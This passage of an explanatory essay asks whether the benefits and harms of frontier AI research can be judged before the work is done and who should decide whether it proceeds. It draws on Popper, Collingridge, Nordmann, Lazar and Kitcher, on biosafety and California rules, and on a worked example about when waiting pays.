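# Can the benefits and harms of frontier AI research be judged in advance, and who should decide whether it proceeds?

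## What it means to judge research before it is done

Advance assessment means judging a research project's likely benefits and harms before the work begins. Funders and ethics boards already do this for experiments on people and on dangerous germs. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice is newer and more disputed, and it became more urgent in 2026, when senior people at leading AI companies called for slower progress. Some people think researchers can recognise a dangerous project early and hold it back. Others think nobody can tell good directions from bad ones in advance, so inquiry should stay free.

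### The main terms

Frontier AI research is research meant to produce, or likely to lead to, AI systems more capable than the best that exist. The frontier moves as new models are released, which makes it hard to define in law with a fixed number. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says most of the company's 2026 models fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A project can therefore be frontier research without meeting the legal definition. Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower.

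Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Much of science fits this definition, including organic chemistry and statistics. The United States Government (2024) therefore reserved closer oversight for a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", in a policy on biological research that it has since replaced. Research fell into this class if experts could reasonably anticipate that someone might use its results, with little or no modification, to do serious harm.

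Curiosity-driven research is research that someone chooses because the question interests them, without a planned application. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's guide to research statistics, similarly defines basic research as work done to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". A curiosity-driven project can also be dual-use, because that term refers to how the results can be used, whatever the researcher's motive. For example, a mathematician who studies why large neural networks learn at all may have no product in mind and still help someone train a stronger model.

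Restraint means not doing research, or delaying, limiting or not publishing it, because of what it may lead to. A laboratory that drops a project because the grant ran out is therefore not showing restraint. A moratorium is a temporary halt, agreed or imposed, to a whole kind of research.

### Four things an assessor might predict

Asking whether a research project will turn out well can mean asking for any of four predictions: what the research will find, what people will build with it, who will use it and how, or whether its total effect will be good. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how different these predictions are.

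The "finding" of a training run is a model with certain abilities, and an assessor could have predicted some of Mythos's abilities before training began. The British government's AI Security Institute had tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and had seen them improve fast. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos, when testers directed it and gave it network access, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected Mythos to hack better than the last model, but the size of the improvement was harder to predict. Anthropic's technical report on the model described a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model across many benchmarks.

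Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This exposes a gap in pretraining loss, one of the better forecasting tools. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at that point. But it leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, among other things.

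Even an assessor who had foreseen the model's hacking skill exactly could not have known from it what people would build. One use was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations access to the model, with $100 million worth of credits, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own code before such a model became widely available. But attackers can use the same ability to find flaws. Which tools people make first, and which they make well, depends on the ingenuity and money of people the assessor doesn't know.

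It is even harder to predict who will use the tools and how, though the developer has some control over this. Axios reported in *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) that Anthropic selected a group of technology and cybersecurity companies to test the model before it released similar ones to the public. During those months, Anthropic decided who the authorised users were, so no one had to forecast that. Once similar models are public, both the users and the uses have to be forecast. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what these systems can do depends on the prompts, the tools connected to them and the products around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might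 misuse their systems.

The total effect of a model is also hard to judge. To decide whether Mythos did more good than harm, somebody would have to weigh the break-ins it made possible against those it prevented, and nobody keeps a record of break-ins that did not happen. They would also have to compare the actual world with one in which Anthropic never trained the model, and in which a competitor might have trained something similar a few months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, describes the downstream consequences of AI as diffuse, systemic and very hard to characterise with confidence even when they are already under way. It gives the example of an online forum about ChatGPT, where talk of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists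 reported it. If the effects of a product in daily use can go unreported for half a year, an assessor working before the product exists has little evidence to judge by.

The predictions get harder partly because each one inherits the errors of those before it. If an assessor had an 80% chance of getting each of the four right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of getting all four right would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. (The 80% is illustrative and probably too high for the total effect.) They also get harder because the outcome depends more and more on other people's choices. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI systems and how societies govern them, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. If he is right, forecasting the total effect partly means forecasting how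 well people will behave, including those who read the forecast.

The ranking has exceptions, because a vague question can be easier than a precise one that comes earlier in the chain. It is obvious that somebody will try to misuse a strong hacking tool, but not what the next model will score on a hacking test. Regulators make use of this. The policy that replaced the US government's 2024 rules (United States Government, 2026) bars federal money for experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. A reviewer has to predict a laboratory result and then judge what it *could* lead to. Officials did most of the weighing of benefits against harms when they wrote the list.

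### When a choice can be made, and what can still be undone

Research can be stopped at several points between the first idea and the finished product. Better information becomes available over time, but it also becomes harder to act on. This trade-off is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

When research is still an idea, the researcher knows the question, the earlier literature and little else, and loses almost nothing by dropping the idea. Doing so leaves no trace, which makes this the hardest kind of restraint to study, and others can still have the same idea. Under the 2026 policy, American biologists must nevertheless judge at this stage whether a proposed experiment is dangerous as the list defines it, and attest to the answer in writing, before they apply for federal funds.

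A funder sees more: aims, methods, staff and a budget. Refusal at this point does little harm and can be reversed, since the laboratory can revise the plan and apply again. The United States Government is setting up an independent body to review borderline proposals, and this body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. However, a funding decision binds only people who need the money. According to the government's policy, stopping privately funded work of this kind would take further legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. An AI company that pays for its own research has no outside funder of this sort to review it.

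During the experiment, real results begin to replace guesses. The United States Government's 2024 policy gave this as a reason for continuous review, since life sciences research "can produce unanticipated results" that a single check at the start will miss. Under the 2026 rules, a researcher whose federally funded work turns out to fit the definition of prohibited research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Stopping does not erase what the researchers have learned, and even if they destroy a sample, they will still know how they made it.

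A large AI training run should be judged separately from a small experiment, because it produces the powerful system itself, while the experiment produces only knowledge about how to build one. Before the run, developers have forecasts from smaller models. Some also have published safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains are used to name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for it, evaluators can have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed going further. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits, based on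 pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

After the training run, the developer has spent the money but can still delete the model or lock it away. More likely, its own staff will start using it. California law accounts for this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

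Publication is close to irreversible, since nobody can recall an idea once others have read it, but authors can control its timing and detail. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, says they can wait until protective measures exist, release weaker versions first and watch what happens, or show the work only to trusted colleagues. In its view, these methods guarantee nothing, but they make misuse less convenient and can buy time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is an example of research published with such precautions. The researchers ran their experiments on a sealed virtual network, informed the Government of Canada of the results, and left some operational details out of the paper, on the grounds that the methods needed to establish the threat could also help somebody build better malware. They had an obvious party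 to warn, but the Partnership on AI points out that somebody who discovers how to make realistic fake video does not, because the weakness lies in human eyesight and no vendor can patch it.

By the time it releases a model, a developer knows most of what testing can reveal. California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, but does not require them to get permission. After release, a developer can still switch off the model or restrict who uses it if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

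The discussion so far describes what someone inside the project could know. Outsiders know far less at every stage, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges at the start. The company proposes to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Until such figures are routine, a regulator and a chief scientist will assess the same training run using very different information.

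### Fact, morals and politics

Arguments about judging research in advance often mix a factual question (can anyone foresee the effects?), a moral one (what should researchers do if they can, or if they can't?) and a political one (who should decide whether the research proceeds?).

Whether the benefits and harms of research can be judged in advance is a question of degree. A foreseeable harm is one that a reasonable person in the researcher's position could have expected, which is a much weaker condition than certainty. Under both American policies on biology, the test is whether experts in the field would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very improbable. In California's law, a catastrophic risk must likewise be "foreseeable and material", and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion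 dollars of damage, from a single incident. Harms can be foreseeable even though research is uncertain by nature. The *Frascati Manual* makes uncertainty one of the five criteria an activity must meet to count as research, but a researcher can be unsure what an experiment will show and still be quite sure that one of the possible results is dangerous.

People can agree that the consequences of research are unpredictable and still disagree about whether it should proceed. Defenders of free inquiry argue that because anybody might misuse any finding and nobody can say which, scientists should ask the questions they want to ask. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, observes that society has long tolerated the risk of misuse in the name of academic freedom, and that American ethics boards work under rules that exclude such downstream risks from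 their reviews. She doubts that this should continue. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, also argues from unpredictability, but he calls for a pause. Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure is not precise and offers it as a sign of how many basic disputes remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. Even if he and a defender of free inquiry agreed on everything about what is predictable, they would still disagree about how bad the worst outcome is and whether anybody could correct a mistake afterwards. They would therefore disagree about whether those who want to proceed or those who want to wait must make their case first.

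Even people who agreed on the facts and the morals would still have to agree on who decides whether research proceeds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, cites a World Health Organization framework in which scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private companies share responsibility for biological risks. Sharing responsibility does not determine who prevails when they disagree. The relevant expertise is also divided, so it does not settle who should decide. The researcher is usually the best judge of what an experiment will find, but researchers rarely have training in risk assessment, as the Partnership on AI notes, and may lack the knowledge of history, politics or economics needed to forecast social effects.

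Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Historical cases from physics, biology and AI show what particular scientists foresaw and what their restraint achieved, but people mostly remember the dramatic cases, so they cannot show how often foresight succeeds. Scored forecasts can, because forecasters give a probability before the outcome is known. However, they work only for questions that are resolved fairly soon, so they are better suited to predictions about findings than to predictions about total effects. Comparisons between the predicted and measured abilities of AI models are even more exact, but they concern only findings. Trials of ethical review can show whether review changes what researchers plan and write, but it is much harder to observe whether it prevents harm. Surveys of researchers and the public record who they would like to make the decisions, which is relevant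 to who should make them but does not settle it.

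## Arguments about whether the consequences of research can be known in advance

The best-known argument against advance assessment comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict what people will discover. He was arguing against thinkers such as Karl Marx, who believed they had found laws of historical development. If Popper was right, his argument should apply most of all to research, because its purpose is to discover things.

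### Predicting discoveries

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in the five steps that Popper gave in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
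4. So there can be no theoretical history that works the way theoretical physics does.
5. So "historicism", the project of forecasting history from its supposed laws, fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper argues for it on the grounds that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full, with the evidence for it, would already have made it. McDonough illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who used the food supply and population growth of his day to predict mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and population control, and his prediction failed.

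If predicting a discovery means stating its content, step 2 is almost true by definition. But an assessor seldom needs the content. A mathematician looking for a fast way to factor very large numbers doesn't know what the method would be, or whether one exists. She can still know that it would break a widely used kind of encryption, because that encryption relies on factoring being slow.

Popper accepted conditional predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") but distinguished them from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. His argument therefore counts against any unconditional forecast of what a line of research will do to the world over decades, since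 that depends on later discoveries, including discoveries about how to repair any damage. It still allows predictions about kinds of result. For example, if a training run produces a model that can break into networks, and the developer lets anybody download it, some people will probably use it to break into networks. The argument applies as much to hopeful prophecies, such as the claim that AI research will end disease, as to fearful ones like Malthus's.

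Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Many AI forecasts extend a trend, such as the rise in hacking skill that the AI Security Institute recorded. Extending that trend is reasonable if the forecaster knows what drives it, such as more computing power or better training methods, and has grounds to expect those improvements to continue.

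Publishing a forecast can also stop it from coming true. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and change their practices to prevent the revolution he had predicted. Marx wanted the revolution, but someone who publishes a warning about dangerous research wants the predicted harm to be prevented.

Popper thought large plans would always have unforeseen effects, so he recommended "piecemeal social engineering," in which planners pursue one specific goal at a time, look for unintended harm, and correct it before going further.

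### Correcting mistakes instead of predicting them

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are or will be and still be able to change the technology. The Collingridge dilemma is that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now the effects are plain, but changing how people build and use cars is slow and expensive.

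Much of the information needed to predict a technology's effects does not exist early in its development. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people build it into products and use it at scale. By then it has often become what Collingridge called "entrenched", meaning that other technologies depend on it and would have to change too if it were changed.

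Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. People who make early decisions about a technology don't know all the possible outcomes, so they cannot weigh them by probability. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon repair it.

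*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect the rest of his advice. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to choose projects with low fixed costs when they could not tell what a mistake would cost, and to build many small units instead of a few large ones. He drew on cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle to list features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He thought competition made correction harder, because rivals try to improve the same design and stop exploring others.

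Frontier AI research has several of these features. The largest training runs need enormous capital and specialised data centres, and companies compete to improve broadly similar models. Some choices are still easier to correct than others, such as keeping a model on the developer's own servers rather than offering it for download.

Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy depends on the same kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Corrigibility costs money, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, in which case the money is wasted. When a problem is urgent (one of Croy's examples is the search for a cure for AIDS), a less flexible approach can be the reasonable one. Croy adds that if ignorance were complete, people would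 have no reason to prefer the correctable path and might as well choose at random.

Collingridge held that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system alone, without knowing what will happen to it. He was partly right, since a planner in 1908 who had never thought of smog could still have seen that a city rebuilt around the car would be expensive to rebuild again. But deciding how much to sacrifice for flexibility requires some estimate of how bad the mistakes could be, and there Croy's objection holds. Croy's own recommendation is more modest. He suggests that when several versions of a technology are being developed, at least some should be easy to correct. He also thinks the dilemma is overstated, because most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and hopeless entrenchment. In 1990, for instance, nobody could predict every effect of adopting electric cars, but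 people could forecast the effects much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the automobile.

### When an "if" turns into a "then"

Even if conditional predictions survive Popper's argument, they can mislead people who forget the condition. Nordmann (2007) argues in *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, that this happens often. A writer supposes that some remote technology is possible, draws a consequence that demands attention now, and then treats the technology as if it were on its way. Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If scientists could abolish ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. Without the condition, this becomes the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

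Extending a trend can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes, it might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann answers that no existing trend led from steering a spelling device to transmitting thoughts.

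His main complaint is that speculation uses up ethical concern, which is scarce. He thinks people who debate thought-controlled machines are neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' movements and moods. He also thinks speculation shifts the burden of proof onto sceptics. Those who warned about global warming had to show that the trend was real, but enthusiasts for human enhancement expect sceptics to justify their lack of interest. He further argues that nobody can intelligibly imagine being a different kind of creature, but this argument is about remaking human beings and has little bearing on AI research.

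Nordmann's targets included artificial intelligence, however. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption. Nordmann accused Bostrom of treating the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to take it seriously. He also criticized the proposal to prepare criminal law for machines that act on their own. Now that language models can carry out multi-stage attacks on computer networks, these look like poor targets. Others have held up better, such as indefinite life extension, which is still only a vision. If ethicists had followed Nordmann's advice, they would have avoided some wasted effort, but they would also have lost nearly twenty years of preparation for a technology with very high stakes. Attention is scarce, as he says, but it should not go only to what is likely, because a 1% chance of a catastrophe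 can deserve more thought than a near-certain nuisance.

Nordmann thought ethicists could still discuss the future by examining the visions that researchers now use to justify their funding. Ethicists can ask how credible those visions are and which acknowledged problems they would solve. This approach clearly applies to frontier AI research, since some companies openly aim to build AI that surpasses people.

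### Hazards in place of prophecies

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, accepts much of this criticism but still defends "anticipatory ethics", which means identifying the ethical problems of an emerging technology early enough to shape it for the better. He makes this argument in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Some objections to this work are moral. To discuss what powerful AI might do, an ethicist has to assume that AI is or will soon be powerful, which supports AI companies' marketing. Some ethicists overcompensate by predicting doom. Critics then complain that these ethicists ignore people AI harms today and offer no guidance for the more likely futures in which humanity survives but society changes permanently.

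Lazar takes the epistemic objections more seriously. He argues that forecasters often fall into technological determinism, the belief that they can predict a technology's overall effect from its internal properties. Early writers on the internet, for example, thought that because recommendation algorithms could trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion, they inevitably would. Others expected text and images from language models to destroy democratic institutions on their own. In both cases, Lazar says, the reality was more complicated or less dramatic. He adds that futurists rarely hold themselves accountable for past predictions, a problem that scored forecasts are meant to correct.

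He thinks anticipation is called for when four conditions hold: the technology is advancing fast, discoveries could reach all of society soon after researchers make them, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone can influence which outcome occurs. He considers the speed of AI progress obvious. He also considers the range of outcomes wide, since even fairly ordinary AI might multiply economic growth tenfold or make networked computers impossible to defend. AI developers can influence the outcome by building safeguards into the system itself, whereas an ethicist can advise on whether to permit human cloning but cannot change how cloning works.

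The gap between discovery and use is the most contested condition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that research usually takes a long time to become products, which would leave time to wait and see. Lazar replies that AI can spread through a software update. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010, he says, a new method for predicting which links people would click could go from an academic conference to 700 million Facebook users within months.

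The four conditions show that foresight would be valuable, but not that anybody has it. To make it achievable, Lazar asks which features of a technology, in the society that will use it, make particular good or bad outcomes more likely, rather than trying to predict its total effect. He calls these features hazards and opportunities. His main example is the AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Agents extend the power of whoever controls them, and they are entering an economy in which a few large platforms already have considerable power over their users. Agents will therefore tend to concentrate power further, although other forces may offset that tendency. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, and designers and regulators can use it to decide where to intervene.

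Such predictions are only as reliable as the knowledge behind them. Lazar places their limit at the "technological horizon", which he defines as the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and about present social, political and economic structures. If the AI system is purely hypothetical, almost nothing constrains speculation about it, and nobody can influence it except by stopping all AI research. If society might also change in any direction, the forecaster has to invent the society in which the system would operate.

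Lazar believes this method answers the moral objections too. He says that whether concern about future harms draws attention away from present ones is an empirical question that cannot be settled by reasoning alone. He also says that conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype, but this does not answer Nordmann's complaint that people drop the condition. A careful author may write "if agents become reliable" and still see the headline "agents will take over". Lazar's method can make forecasters more careful, but it has much less effect on how other people repeat their forecasts.

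Lazar has a better answer to the charge that warnings tend to look foolish in retrospect, which is that a warning will tend to look false if people heed it. Researchers warned that machine-learning systems would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities when institutions used them to make decisions. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared, so the warning can look overblown. Lazar argues that the harm stayed small because researchers had exposed the bias, proposed remedies and opposed the use of systems that nobody could fix.

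Taken alone, this reasoning would excuse any failed prediction, since anybody can say that the disaster didn't happen because people listened. But evidence also supports the bias warning. Researchers found that facial recognition systems were less accurate for some groups than for others, and developers changed the systems in response. The claim that a system will be biased if developers take no care therefore passed a test, even though the large-scale harm did not follow. Anyone judging a past warning about research should look for similar evidence that the danger was real and that somebody then made a change in response.

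Lazar treats transformative AI as the doubtful case. He defines it as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every sector of society and whose abilities are hard to anticipate in detail. He compares forecasting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what would follow from a genie granting infinite wishes. He thinks ethics beyond the technological horizon is generally a bad strategy, because it seldom recommends specific actions and better evidence later makes it redundant. But he suspects that transformative AI is within the horizon. He sees a real prospect that it will arrive within a decade, probably from today's leading companies and with a design substantially similar to current AI, and he expects the world it enters to be broadly familiar.

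This last assumption is the weakest. AI that transforms nearly every sector would soon change the social structures that the forecaster holds fixed. Lazar acknowledges this, and says that in this case holding the rest of society constant would be riskier than letting it vary. He suggests tracing how transformative AI could change present institutions step by step, which is better grounded than imagining the society that results ten years later. He also offers two safer approaches that don't require forecasting how events will unfold. Ethicists can criticise a company's stated aims, for instance by asking how a "safe" superintelligence would remain under democratic control. They can also identify which assumptions in present institutions would fail, such as the assumption that all people have roughly equal abilities.

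### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Lazar's method produces a list of hazards, which may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central obstacle to measuring the risks of frontier AI. The economist Frank Knight used the word "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. With frontier AI, people cannot even list all the possible events. When regulators ask whether a new drug damages the liver, they already know what liver damage is and what it does to patients, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. But they cannot assign a probability to an AI catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

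A simple insurance model makes the problem precise. Suppose N(t) catastrophes happen by time t, and they cause losses Z₁, Z₂ and so on. The total loss is then

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

To use the formula, an insurer needs to know how often catastrophes occur and how large the losses tend to be. Estimating the losses requires some idea of what could go wrong, and past events are an unreliable guide to that. Carpenter and colleagues use the writer Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

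Their remedy is to speculate more, in an organised way. They divide catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined ones. One group would write detailed scenarios, moving events from the unimagined category into the imagined one. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do, and the process would repeat. The United States government already asks for part of this in terrorism insurance. It has had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the time and the wind.

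Nordmann might see this as institutionalizing the if-and-then. Detailed scenarios do carry a danger, because each added detail can only lower a story's probability but may make it more convincing. That is a good reason to separate the people who write the scenarios from those who estimate the odds, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. They expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because estimators would give an implausible story a low probability. The process cannot reveal how many catastrophes remain unimagined, and they acknowledge that it would only reduce this ignorance.

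### What waiting is worth

People who don't know enough to decide can also wait for more evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difficulty this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge's advice applies to these measures as well as to the technology, so a rule that a government can easily repeal is safer to adopt early.

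A worked example shows when it is worth waiting. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,500, in some common unit of benefit and harm. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60 on average, so giving up, which is worth 0, is better. Now suppose the researchers can delay the project at a loss of 10, and the delay gives them some chance of discovering the harm if it exists. They stop if they find it and go ahead if they don't.

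| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 90 | 150 | 0 | −60 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay that reveals the harm 80% of the time | 90 | 30 | 10 | +50 |
| Delay that reveals the harm 20% of the time | 90 | 120 | 10 | −40 |

Delay is worthwhile only if it provides enough information to justify a different decision. The more informative delay turns a bad project into a good one. The less informative delay is better than going ahead at once but worse than giving up, because even when it turns up nothing, the chance of harm has fallen only from 10% to about 8%, and the project is still not worth pursuing. The delay would have to reveal the harm at least 47% of the time to be better than giving up.

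The example assumes that the delay never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly stopped one harmless project in ten, the value of the better delay would fall from 50 to 41. The example also assumes that nobody can undo the loss. If the researchers could repair most of the damage, reducing the loss to 100, going ahead at once would be worth 80 and the better delay 78, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile. This illustrates Collingridge's case for corrigible decisions.

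Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a natural area that could not be restored once developed. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, developing it now has an extra disadvantage, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. This holds even for decision-makers who do not mind risk.

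A pause in frontier AI research would therefore be more useful if researchers spent it studying existing models than if everybody just waited. Its usefulness would also depend on the kind of harm. Nobody can design a test for a harm they have not imagined, so if the main danger is among the unlisted outcomes that worry Carpenter and colleagues, a delay could easily have less than a 20% chance of revealing it.

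## Arguments for and against restraint on curiosity-driven research

Researchers who can foresee that a project might do harm have to decide whether to continue it. According to one long tradition, they should follow their curiosity and leave the consequences to others. Its critics reply that scientists have the same duty of care toward other people as everyone else.

### The case for free inquiry

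Defenders of free inquiry often start from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). As Kitcher (2001) recounts in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Mill gave four reasons for letting people express opinions that others reject. An opinion everybody is sure of may be false. A false opinion may contain some truth. A true opinion becomes a prejudice if nobody contests it, and people who never have to defend it forget what it means.

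Mill was defending opinions, but research also involves action. Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, places it between thinking and doing. Mill thought that circumstances could turn an opinion into a harmful act. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His argument therefore strongly supports publishing a theory of how neural networks learn, but gives weaker support to training a powerful network.

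Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave a more practical defence in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). In his best-known example, he argued that the real work behind radio was James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz's detection of them, and that neither man had cared whether the waves were useful. He thought Guglielmo Marconi, who got the credit for radio, had only added the last technical details. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, made a similar case to President Truman in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He wanted the government to pay for basic research and let scientists choose their own subjects, because he thought progress came from "the free play of free intellects".

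Such examples show that research can be useful even when nobody planned it to be. They don't show how often this happens, because Flexner chose successes. Curiosity-driven research can also have unplanned harms. Maxwell's waves are used to guide missiles as well as to broadcast concerts. Flexner and Bush must therefore also assume that the benefits of new knowledge have outweighed the harms overall. This is plausible for the research they had in mind, but a good average is little evidence that a particular project with an obvious danger will do more good than harm. It also doesn't rule out a single future loss larger than all the past gains.

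The harm done by restraint is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people whom an abandoned project would have helped. Kitcher wrote in 2001 that biologists had understood the molecular cause of sickle-cell anaemia for half a century without finding a successful way to tackle it. In 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment that edits patients' own blood stem cells using CRISPR, a tool that grew out of research on how bacteria resist viruses. Anyone who had judged either line of research by its medical results in 2001 would have undervalued it. But every project uses money, equipment and talent that could have gone to another. Kitcher points out that even harmless research can be unjustified because of the good its researchers fail to do elsewhere.

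Some defenders add that knowledge is neutral, so the blame for any harm belongs to whoever uses it. Flexner blamed human folly, rather than scientists, for the use of chemistry and aircraft in war. Kitcher sums up this view as "Science proposes, society disposes" and tests it by imagining a researcher who is about to work out how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish so that they explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Anybody with a kitchen could use the recipe to kill, and it has no good use. Even people who believe knowledge is neutral may agree that the researcher should stop, although they would call the case extreme. Once they agree, they are judging research by its likely consequences, and the remaining disagreement is about how often those consequences are clear enough to act on.

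Scientists who leave the consequences of their work to society should check that somebody is dealing with them. The planners of the Human Genome Project set aside money to study its ethical and social effects, and scholars soon warned that employers and insurers would use genetic tests against people. According to Kitcher, almost nobody had acted on the warnings more than a decade after the project began, although most of the problems had fairly simple solutions in principle. The United States Congress did not ban genetic discrimination in employment and health insurance until 2008.

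### Kitcher's argument for leaving some questions alone

Kitcher argues for restraint on research into supposed natural differences in ability between races or sexes. He thinks the freedom Mill valued most was the freedom to choose and pursue one's own idea of a good life, and he argues that some research takes this freedom away from people who already have too little of it.

He imagines a society in which an underprivileged group suffers partly because people once believed that its members were naturally unsuited to desirable roles. Few people say so in public any more, but many still half believe it. Scientists now propose to investigate whether the belief is true. Kitcher's argument runs as follows:

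1. If people think the evidence supports the old belief, the belief will spread again. If they think the evidence refutes it, attitudes will hardly change.
2. If the belief spreads, the group's lives will get worse, for example because the government withdraws social programmes. If the belief does not spread, their lives will not noticeably improve.
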